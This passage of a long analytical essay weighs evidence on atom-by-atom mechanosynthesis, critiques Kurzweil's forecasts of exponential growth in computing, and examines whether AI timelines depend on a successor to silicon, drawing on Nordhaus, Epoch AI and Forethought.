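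Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Merkle and Freitas are among the co-authors. CBN had published little until recently. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post on Somewhereville, a CBN researcher says that the company had been filing patent applications instead of publishing journal articles.

An ordinary microscope tip makes a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. CBN's solution was to turn the microscope around. The moving probe has a flat silicon top, which becomes the workpiece. On the surface opposite stand tall molecules, each with three legs, a rigid cage and a reactive group at the top. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that produces an image of the flat silicon, and it also serves as the tool. To remove one hydrogen atom, the operator does the following:

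1. Raise the voltage until the iodine atom that caps the molecule breaks off, which exposes a reactive carbon atom.
2. Line the molecule up with the chosen hydrogen atom.
3. Set the voltage to zero, so that no current flows, and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres (a twentieth of a nanometre) until the hydrogen moves over to the carbon.
4. Pull back and inspect the site with a fresh molecule.

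This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

Building requires adding atoms as well as removing them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), also from CBN, reports adding carbon atoms to silicon in pairs. The group removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the silicon and pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the gap. When the tool pulled back, the carbon pair stayed behind in 184 of 197 attempts. The group used nine pairs to draw an X. It also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest in the study.

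Building two of these chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so the whole sequence has about a 70 percent chance of working. That is impressive chemistry, but the partial gate that Merkle and colleagues designed contains 87,595 carbon atoms. A machine that placed them in pairs and could not correct mistakes would need an error rate of about one in 60,000 per placement to have an even chance of placing them all correctly.

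Speed is an even bigger gap. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported in September 2026 that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had used an AI system to automate the positioning of molecules. According to Techno-Science's *This AI builds a material, molecule by molecule*, the system took more than 25 hours and about 900 operations to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. Each move took about a minute, and an operator sometimes had to repair the tip.

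Drexler's processor would weigh about 10^-16 kilograms, roughly as much as five billion carbon atoms. A single machine placing one atom a minute would take over 9,000 years to build it, but at the million steps per second that Drexler considers possible, the job would take less than an hour and a half.

### Smalley's objection: the wrong reaction

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought the idea was chemically impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms.

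Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed using fingers. His machines would position a reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to one another.

Smalley then made a better objection. He agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they need water and can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He said a robot arm working in a vacuum could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably. Drexler answered that the position, the reactants or the neighbouring chemical groups could be changed until the right reaction dominates.

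Experiments can now test this. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used CBN's carbon-carrying tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, which is the kind of trouble Smalley predicted.

The cause was a version of the sticky-finger problem. When the tool pulls back, some bond has to break, and the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium atom that holds it is fairly weak. The group replaced the germanium with carbon, which bonds more strongly to the pair, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool kept its carbon and removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) and all 100 at 77 kelvin. Cowie and colleagues got their high success rates for adding carbon by preparing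 the site with hydrogen. Drexler had named both remedies in 2003.

Drexler has therefore won the argument about whether this kind of control is possible at all. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a reassessment on a cryonics website, calls fat and sticky fingers "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", at least in these limited systems. (Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, has an obvious interest in molecular repair.)

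CBN has not yet disproved Smalley's prediction that the list of possible reactions would be short. Its inverted microscope can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, attach a pair of carbon atoms to silicon and extend that pair to four atoms. CBN has not reported building a piece of diamond with it. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent, which is far too high for a part with tens of thousands of atoms. CBN also hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private, so other laboratories will have to repeat the work.

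### Jones's objection: heat, stickiness and no path

The physicist Richard Jones objects that Drexler's machines are modelled on large ones and don't account for how different things are at the nanoscale, though he does not claim that they break any physical law. In a 2008 essay that the Foresight Institute quotes at length, he writes that heat makes nanoscale parts constantly shake and flex, while surface forces make them stick together. Cells use soft materials that exploit these conditions, but Jones saw no evidence that complex, rigid machinery could survive them.

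For computers, the reply about heat is fairly strong. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* has a chapter on how far thermal motion displaces parts, and a section on the errors it causes in logic rods. The size of the effect depends on stiffness. A part held in place with stiffness k_s shakes by about

x = √(k_B T / k_s)

where k_B T is the thermal energy, 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Merkle and colleagues calculate a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for a single joint. That gives a shake of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A long, thin link would bend more, but a designer can allow for motion of this size.

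*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and Merkle, answers the stickiness objection by noting that designers have known about the problem since 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings without lubricant. In 1987, Drexler analysed bearing shapes with little static friction. The later computer largely avoids the issue because it has no sliding surfaces, and each joint can turn on single chemical bonds. Jones's strongest examples are medical robots in the bloodstream, where proteins would clog the machinery, but a computer could stay sealed in a vacuum.

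The factory would be harder to run. Jones wrote that machines which worked only in a vacuum and at low temperature would have almost no economic importance. A supporter objected in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, that such factories could still pay for themselves. Jones replied that industrial processes needing either an extreme vacuum or liquid helium are already very expensive, and he couldn't immediately think of one that needed both, as CBN's carbon placement does. CBN's silicon removal at 77 kelvin is some progress, because it needs only liquid nitrogen for cooling.

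Progress from today's chemistry towards a working factory has been slower than forecast. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* reports Drexler's 1986 prediction of molecular assemblers within 30 years. Kurzweil's 2005 book expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. About twenty years after that book, in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones found little progress on the six practical problems he had identified in 2005. Some supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment, but Jones asks why, if the technology were easy, nobody in China had built it. He also doubts that AI will rescue the programme if its basic design principles are wrong. The post does not discuss CBN's experiments, which are evidence of some progress, though most of the work remains.

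Drexler's proposed path begins closer to Jones's position than their dispute suggests. He would use self-assembly to make molecular machines that work in liquid, then use those to build stiffer machines with better control. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists both Drexler and Jones among those who think this "soft" route more promising than moving atoms with microscopes. The physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about microscopes. The best recent evidence for Drexler's chemistry has come from microscope work, which Drexler did not favour.

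### What a first success would look like

The result to watch for is a working joint, because placing more atoms on silicon will not settle much about whether such computers can be built. The joint would have two rigid parts, built atom by atom with positioned tools, that move against each other and reliably block or release a third. Making one would take a long series of correct steps, probably with automatic repair of mistakes. It would also let researchers make the first measurements of friction in a part that the designers have so far only simulated.

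A joint would show that the computer can work, but making it cheap would also require tools that can make other tools. Chemists now make CBN's tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, and the operator moves to a fresh one after each transfer. If positioned tools could build or reload other tools, and each generation placed atoms faster than the last, Drexler's argument about price would have its first experimental support.

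## The case that no successor is guaranteed

Sceptics can accept nearly everything Kurzweil says about S-curves and still reject the forecast. One S-curve ends when a device reaches its physical limits, and the next begins when somebody finds a better device and learns to make it cheaply. The first event doesn't determine when the second happens, so decades could pass between them. Kurzweil expects research money to flow to possible replacements, which improves the odds of finding one, but physics and chemistry may not allow a better or cheaper switch.

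Gaps like this have already opened in other parts of computing. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes one in DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory. For about twenty years, chip capacity quadrupled every three years. After 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Growth in capacity per dollar slowed as well, and no new kind of memory arrived in time to keep up the old rate. Processor clock speeds also fell far short of the forecast in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which used an industry roadmap to project them as far as 2016.

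Kurzweil usually replies that the measure that matters is computations per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber think this is reasonable for clock speed, and they found computations per dollar still growing exponentially when they wrote. But his reply doesn't answer the memory example, because memory per dollar is also a measure of price-performance, and the 2005 book had claimed exponential growth for "every aspect" of information technology.

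### Do five paradigms make a law?

Five paradigms have only four handovers between them. If something has worked s times in n trials and nothing else is known about it, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that it works next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Four successful handovers out of four give a 5/6, or 83 percent, chance of a fifth. Those are good odds, but they don't make a fifth handover a law, and the estimate does not cover whether the successor arrives on time.

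The count of four may also be too high. The economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices. The relay computers in his data date from 1939 to 1944, and the vacuum-tube machines start in 1942. Tubes overtook relays almost as soon as relay computers existed, so relay computing was hardly a mature technology that had levelled off. Integrated circuits consist of transistors, so they changed how manufacturers made and connected the switches but kept the same kind of switch.

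Moving from silicon to single molecules would change the switch, and even nanotubes would change the material that carries the current. The closest precedents are the moves from relays to vacuum tubes and from vacuum tubes to transistors. Both succeeded, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next transition a 75 percent chance of success. But the rule assumes that each transition is an independent trial with the same odds, which is doubtful when the devices have so little in common.

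Kurzweil's concession to Kelly means that he doesn't rest the whole case on counting, but the objection stands against the chart.

### How steady was the growth?

Nordhaus's figures match Kurzweil's fairly well after the Second World War but poorly before it. He finds that gains were around 3 percent a year until the 1940s, about the same as in the economy as a whole, and averaged 45 percent a year from 1945. His statistical test puts the break at 1944, although it can't clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones.

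This weakens the evidence from the part of the chart that predates integrated circuits. If rapid growth began in the mid-1940s, it had lasted less than twenty years when chips came into use.

After 1945, the fall in the cost of computing was fast but uneven. Nordhaus's rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 69 percent a year would halve the cost every year:

| Years | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve | Hardware |
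|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 45% | 18 months | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 20 months | Transistors replace tubes |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 23 months | Chips begin to replace separate transistors |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 39 months | Microprocessors spread |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 11 months | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | Microprocessors |

Only two of the accelerations are statistically clear. One began around 1945, when electronics replaced mechanical calculation. The other began around 1985, well into the fifth paradigm, when no new paradigm was replacing it. Nordhaus points out that the enormous gains of the last three decades in his study came from improving a single technology, the microprocessor, whose basic architecture dates from 1946.

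If each new S-curve were steeper than the last, as Kurzweil says, costs should have fallen visibly faster once transistors replaced tubes, but the rate barely changed. That continuity better fits his weaker claim that a new paradigm takes over the work of the old one. It gives some reason to expect costs to keep falling at a similar pace after silicon, but little reason to expect the extra acceleration in his formula.

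Nordhaus saw "no slackening of innovation" up to 2006 and thought computers were approaching the capacity of the human brain.

### How good are the old data?

The early figures are poor. Nordhaus and an assistant found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. That is a small error in a series that has risen a trillionfold, but a large one for a period when the total gain was perhaps tenfold.

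The tenfold figure is Nordhaus's estimate of the improvement from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, put the gain over manual methods at a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil's fitted formula implies that computing per dollar grew about 6,000-fold in the same forty years. These estimates don't measure quite the same thing, and the size of the gain may depend on whether an office calculator or one of the first relay computers represents 1940. Still, they differ too much for a precise doubling time read off the left-hand side of the chart to be reliable.

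Kurzweil's choice of machines adds to the uncertainty. His source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes several chronologies from the web, an article in the magazine *BYTE* and a 1961 history of US Army computers. Chronologies record notable machines, so they are less likely to include a computer that offered worse value than its predecessors. Jaron Lanier, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), asked whether such trends merely connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, faulted Kurzweil in *The Singularity Myth* (2005) for not verifying his data carefully or estimating their uncertainty.

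Nordhaus's much larger sample resolves most of this for the period after 1945, because it shows the same rapid growth. He also checked his index by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The test put the machine at 470 billion times the power of a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion from the index, which chains together several generations of tests.

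The rate still depends on the measure. Between 1969 and 2004, the official US price index for computers and related equipment fell by only about 20 percent a year, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell by about 51 percent a year, partly because buyers pay for more than calculation. In late 2005 an $809 Dell PC contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered the hard drive, software, case and other items. Kurzweil's argument concerns raw calculation, so Nordhaus's measure suits it better.

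In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi found the same looseness in Moore's Law. Moore's 1965 version concerned the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips that anyone could make. In the 1980s and 1990s other people changed the law to a doubling every 18 months, first of transistors, then of processor power, then of computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi argues that none of the common versions fits the historical record.

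Even the figures in Moore's 1975 review don't quite agree. Moore calculated that larger chips and finer features had together produced a 640-fold increase since 1959. He credited the remaining hundredfold increase to "circuit and device cleverness", which brought the total to 64,000 components, close to his 1965 prediction of 65,000. But the chip on his graph was a 16,384-bit memory device, and he plotted it at about 32,000 components.

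In 2002 and 2003 Tuomi applied the same scepticism to claims of exponential growth in computing generally. Kurzweil replied that, if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion. If "several" means three, speed per dollar improved six-millionfold in about 36 years, doubling every 19 months before adjusting for inflation.

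Muehlhauser and Rieber think Tuomi and Kurzweil were talking past each other. Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely for very fast growth. Tuomi had never denied that growth was fast. Comparing two machines gives an average rate, but it can't show that the rate was constant or rising in between. Tuomi's objection therefore still holds, though it weakens Kurzweil's projected dates more than his general claim that computers are getting vastly cheaper.

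### Modis and the ceiling

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, makes a more general argument. Every exponential in the real world, he says, is the early part of an S-curve. The usual mathematical form of an S-curve is the logistic. If a quantity following it has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, its growth rate is

r(1 − f)

where r is the rate at the very start. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower than at the beginning, and the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved.

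In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that the "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive, comes no later than about 13 percent of the way to the ceiling. From that point the quantity can grow by a further factor of about eight. Modis rounds this to one order of magnitude, which would be far too little growth for a Singularity.

The weak step is deciding where the knee is. An exponential has no point at which it turns upward, and the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. A quantity at a thousandth of its ceiling grows only 0.1 percent more slowly than a true exponential, a difference too small to detect in any historical series of computer prices. The formula implies that growth will end, but nobody can calculate the date from it without already knowing the ceiling.

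Kurzweil also has a good answer here, because his claim is about a chain of S-curves, not a single one. Denning (2017) partly supports him, suggesting that information technology may be unusually able to sustain exponential growth. He notes that a supercomputer's speed depends on at least eight technologies besides its chips. If computing had been at its knee in 2000, it should have improved at most about tenfold since then, but Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that processor performance had improved about a hundredfold.

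In his one dated test, Modis wrote that the exponential pattern of change implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, but he expected a slowdown. On any ordinary count, 2025 did not bring that many, which is a fair point against extrapolating a curve of milestones. This has little bearing on computer hardware, and people disagree about what counts as a milestone. Modis's own list merged thirteen sources, and according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, his S-curve fit put the peak at around 1990.

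### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that better hardware would not be enough to produce human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI also needs software, which might come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen used the term "complexity brake" for the tendency of science to get harder as it goes deeper, which would make understanding the brain take longer than an exponential curve suggests.

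Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had answered only the 2001 essay. Whoever is right about the brain, the argument would apply equally if silicon already had a perfect successor.

### How long past successors took

If the pattern holds, a successor should be visible well before it takes over. The two best-documented cases are transistors and integrated circuits. Most of these dates come from Nordhaus and Tuomi:

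| | Transistor | Integrated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First working device | 1947 | 1959 |
| Early products where it beat the old part | Hearing aids and radios, about 1953–54 | Spacecraft, by the mid-1960s |
| Landmark in computers | First transistor computers, 1953–56 | First microprocessor, 1971 |
| Last older machine in Nordhaus's data | 1961 | 1979 |
| Years from first device to replacement | 14 | 20 |

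The 20-year figure for integrated circuits is probably too high. Nordhaus has no separate category for computers built from early, simple chips, so some of his later "transistor" machines may have used such chips.

Vacuum tubes took longer to reach computers. The amplifying tube dates from 1906, and the first tube computer in Nordhaus's data dates from 1942, so a wait of several decades does not prove that a device has failed. But by 1942 manufacturers had been mass-producing tubes for radios for many years, and computer builders could buy them.

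IBM was making nanotube transistors in bulk, at least in the laboratory, in 2001. If they had taken as long as the transistor did to replace its predecessor, they would have replaced silicon by 2015. If they had taken as long as the integrated circuit, they would have done so by 2021. Kurzweil could fairly answer that silicon has lasted longer than he expected, so its successor isn't due yet. Even so, a successor should appear in computers several years before it takes over. Transistor computers appeared five to eight years before the last tube machine, and microprocessors eight years before the last of the older designs. If a new material is to take over by the early 2030s, computers that use it should be on sale now or very soon.

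Some customers should also already prefer the new device to silicon for some job, as hearing-aid makers preferred transistors because tubes were bulky and drained batteries. Its makers should be shipping it in quantity, with fewer defects each year, and its cost per calculation should be falling faster than silicon's. A working laboratory circuit meets none of these conditions and would put the technology roughly where the transistor was around 1950.

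One of Kurzweil's candidates, stacked silicon memory, did arrive on schedule and was already on sale in 2005. The historical pattern is therefore better evidence for three-dimensional silicon than for carbon.

### What a newcomer has to beat

A new device competes with the silicon of the year in which it goes on sale, and silicon keeps improving while engineers develop the alternative. If computing costs fall at a continuous rate r, an advantage of factor A disappears after

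ln A / r

years. At the 1985–95 rate of 74 percent, a tenfold advantage lasted about three years. A device that was ten times better than silicon in 1985 but took ten years to reach the market would have arrived about 170 times worse, unless it had improved in the meantime too. At the slower rate of 1975–85, the same advantage would have lasted almost eleven years.

Manufacturing experience is a further barrier. Moore's 1965 reasoning, as Tuomi reconstructs it, was that a simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it had, so adding components made each one cheaper. But more components also meant more chips with a fault. Suppose each component works with probability p, independently of the others, and one fault ruins the chip. A chip with n components then works with probability pⁿ. If making a chip costs C, the cost per component on a working chip is

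C / (n pⁿ)

The cost per component is lowest when the number of components on a chip, n, is about 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a component works. The chips with the lowest cost per component had about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, which in this simple model corresponds to failure rates of one in ten and one in fifty. For a processor with a billion transistors, the failure rate would be one in a billion. Real chips can have spare circuits, so they tolerate a somewhat higher rate, but the estimate is on the right scale.

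Early silicon chips could sell with only ten components because they competed with boards of separately packaged transistors. The industry then had paying customers for decades while it learned to make larger circuits. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, a publication of the US National Academies, Intel's processors went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. A nanotube company can't sell a ten-transistor processor today, so it has to do much of its learning before it has revenue, or find a niche where small circuits are still worth buying.

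Tuomi adds that silicon developed under unusual economic conditions. For decades the industry could sell almost any improvement it made, so the pace of improvement depended more on supply than on demand. The microprocessor also let chipmakers sell one standard design to everyone, while customers paid for the software that adapted it to each job. A nanotube chip that used ordinary CMOS logic could run the same software, but a DNA or optical computer would need new programs as well as new factories.

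Kurzweil's reply about niche markets is partly persuasive, because transistors also had to displace a technology that was still improving. Computing costs fell by 45 percent a year in the last full decade of vacuum tubes, and transistors still replaced them. The barrier is also lower when the incumbent improves more slowly, and Coyle and Hampton find that computing costs have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. A newcomer with a given advantage now has more time to reach the market than it would have had in 1990.

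The cheapest way to introduce a new chip material may be to use existing silicon factories, as Nantero did when it made its nanotube wafer with standard equipment in 2003. Developers can then draw on some of the industry's experience. Using the same factories also lets chipmakers directly compare the cost of adding nanotubes with the cost of the next improvement in silicon.

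## The case that AI forecasts no longer need a new material

Many people who now forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, expect it to run on silicon. If they are right, when it arrives doesn't depend on how soon a successor to silicon reaches the market, though a new chip material could affect how fast computing grows afterwards.

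### Self-improvement without a hardware curve

The earliest arguments for runaway machine intelligence did not use computer prices. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and he developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). The improvements could be in a machine's chips or its programs.

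This explains why progress might speed up once the first such machine exists, but it gives no way to predict when that machine will be built. Good guessed that it would probably be built before 2000.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied on the same runaway but based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

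If the gap was that large, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. In this pessimistic scenario, further hardware progress depends on AI, whereas Kurzweil expects better hardware to lead to AI.

### Counting the computing used in training

Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, based their early dates on how much computing the brain does. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead estimated how much computing it would take to train a system with the brain's abilities, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount. Unlike Kurzweil's formula, her model capped hardware progress.

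Cotra's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI doing AI research, gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Computing and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, without any new chip material, so with newer data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

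### Where the growth came from

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023.

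These figures are consistent, because training compute is the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and extra spending for the rest. Longer training runs count as spending, because using a chip for twice as long costs about twice as much.

Another Epoch AI analysis, of models released since 2018, separates the length of training runs from the number and speed of the chips. The table below shows what its yearly rates would compound to over ten years. The table also includes improvements in algorithms, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates at threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

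| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 31 times |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 190 times |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 70 times |
| Better algorithms and data | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| All four together | 10.9 times | 24 billion times |

Faster chips account for a factor of 31 in the 24-billion-fold growth, or about 14 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. If chips had not become faster, the other three trends would have reached the same total about 20 months later.

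Better transistors account for only part of the 31. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, projected that Nvidia's planned Rubin chip would be six times as fast as its H100, a leading AI chip of 2024. Using more silicon per chip gives a factor of 2.4, and more efficient silicon gives the remaining 2.5. Of that 2.5, Dean attributed a factor of 1.7 to a newer manufacturing process, which provides the better transistors.

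The 20-month figure is probably too low, though. Without faster chips, developers would have needed 31 times as many chips to do the same work, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. The calculation assumes they could have kept adding chips at the old rate for almost two more years, which gets harder as the number of chips grows.

### How much to trust the algorithm figure

Algorithmic efficiency is the largest and least certain number in the table. Researchers measure it by how much less compute it takes, a year later, to train a model to the same level of ability. Multiplying actual training compute by this saving gives "effective compute", which most current forecasts track.

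The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at two to six times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is ten times, with an 80 percent interval from two to fifty. Ho says the data are poor because developers often keep their training compute secret and models can do well on a benchmark without improving as much at real work. Some of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

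Some software gains appear only at large scale, which is a more awkward problem for the claim that software can replace hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The modern transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in small experiments with 10^15 operations, and about a twenty-sixth with thirty times as many operations.

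For models as large as the leading ones of 2023, the estimated saving over roughly a decade is about 3,360-fold. Earlier work had put it at 22,000-fold, compared with about 32-fold from Moore's law. But for models trained with only 10^16 operations, the saving could be as little as 20-fold, less than the hardware gain.

The table therefore treats algorithms and hardware as more separate than they are. If training compute stopped growing, measured software progress would probably slow too, so forecasters can't rely on software alone to keep progress going at the same pace. This doesn't create a near-term need for nanotubes, because most of the growth in training compute came from buying more chips and using them for longer.

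### What current forecasts assume about chips

Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year, and efficiency would improve 1.35-fold, in line with the historical trend. The leading company's computing would grow faster, about 3.4-fold a year, as it took a larger share of the total. The forecast relies on ordinary silicon, including chips that Nvidia had already announced or was rumoured to be planning.

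In most simulations with the AI Futures Project's newer model, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. The model does not include AI improving hardware. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines then shortened slightly again.

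Legg's forecast is shorter still. His provisional estimate is a 65% chance that minimal AGI, an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, will arrive before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). No company could develop a new transistor material and put it into mass production in the thirteen months between that report and 2028, so if Legg is right, silicon will be enough.

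The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

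*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but none involves a successor to silicon.

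### Three feedback loops

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. Davidson's work with Houlden supplies part of the paper's estimate for software.

That estimate starts with the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that developers would train GPT-6, then a future model, with 10^29 operations, a hundred thousand times as many. If a brain's operations and a computer's are equally useful, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the operations needed for training by five factors of ten. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could remove another four to ten, for a total of nine to fifteen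 and a midpoint of twelve.

Chip technology could improve by about two factors of ten under the current paradigm, or about six if engineers find something that approaches the Landauer limit. Chip production could grow by about five factors of ten using energy captured on Earth. A successor to silicon would therefore add at most about four factors of ten to a total of about 23, which includes software gains, unless computers can avoid erasing bits. These estimates come from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and the software figure is especially speculative. But even if that figure were several factors of ten too high, the successor would still account for a modest share of the total.

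Software can also change much faster than a factory. The main objection is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments. Economists often describe such a situation with a formula in which neither of two inputs can fully replace the other:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K the computing available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, with all three set to 1 today. Suppose ρ is −0.2, a value that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers. If labour grows without limit while computing stays fixed, the second term shrinks to zero and Y approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. The equal weights are a simplification, but the result is close to Forethought's figure of about 30.

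A ceiling of 30 would still allow ten years of software progress in four months, if ideas didn't get harder to find. A more negative ρ would lower the ceiling sharply. With ρ at −1, the pace of research could only double, and extra computing would matter a great deal.

Trammell (2026) adds, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that a million AI researchers are useful only if someone can divide the work among them. They may repeat one another's experiments, and some computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence can't show when. Unlike more of the same chips, faster chips could shorten the experiments that have to run in sequence.

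### Why spending can't do the work forever

A forecast based on spending is weak because spending can't keep growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If its spending kept tripling every year, it would reach about $109 trillion in 2033, roughly the output of the world economy today. If spending later grew by only 3 percent a year while price-performance continued to improve by 49 percent a year, price-performance would account for more than 90 percent of the growth in hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale.

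AI might raise the limit by making the economy grow much faster. But very capable AI would have to arrive before the money ran short, as most of the forecasts above assume it will.

The other sources of growth in training compute have limits too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used for the largest training runs. Developers can make up the difference by giving those runs a larger share of the total, but only until the share reaches 100 percent. Runs can't keep getting longer either, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can still finish first. Epoch AI estimates that an end to longer runs could slow the growth of training compute after 2027.

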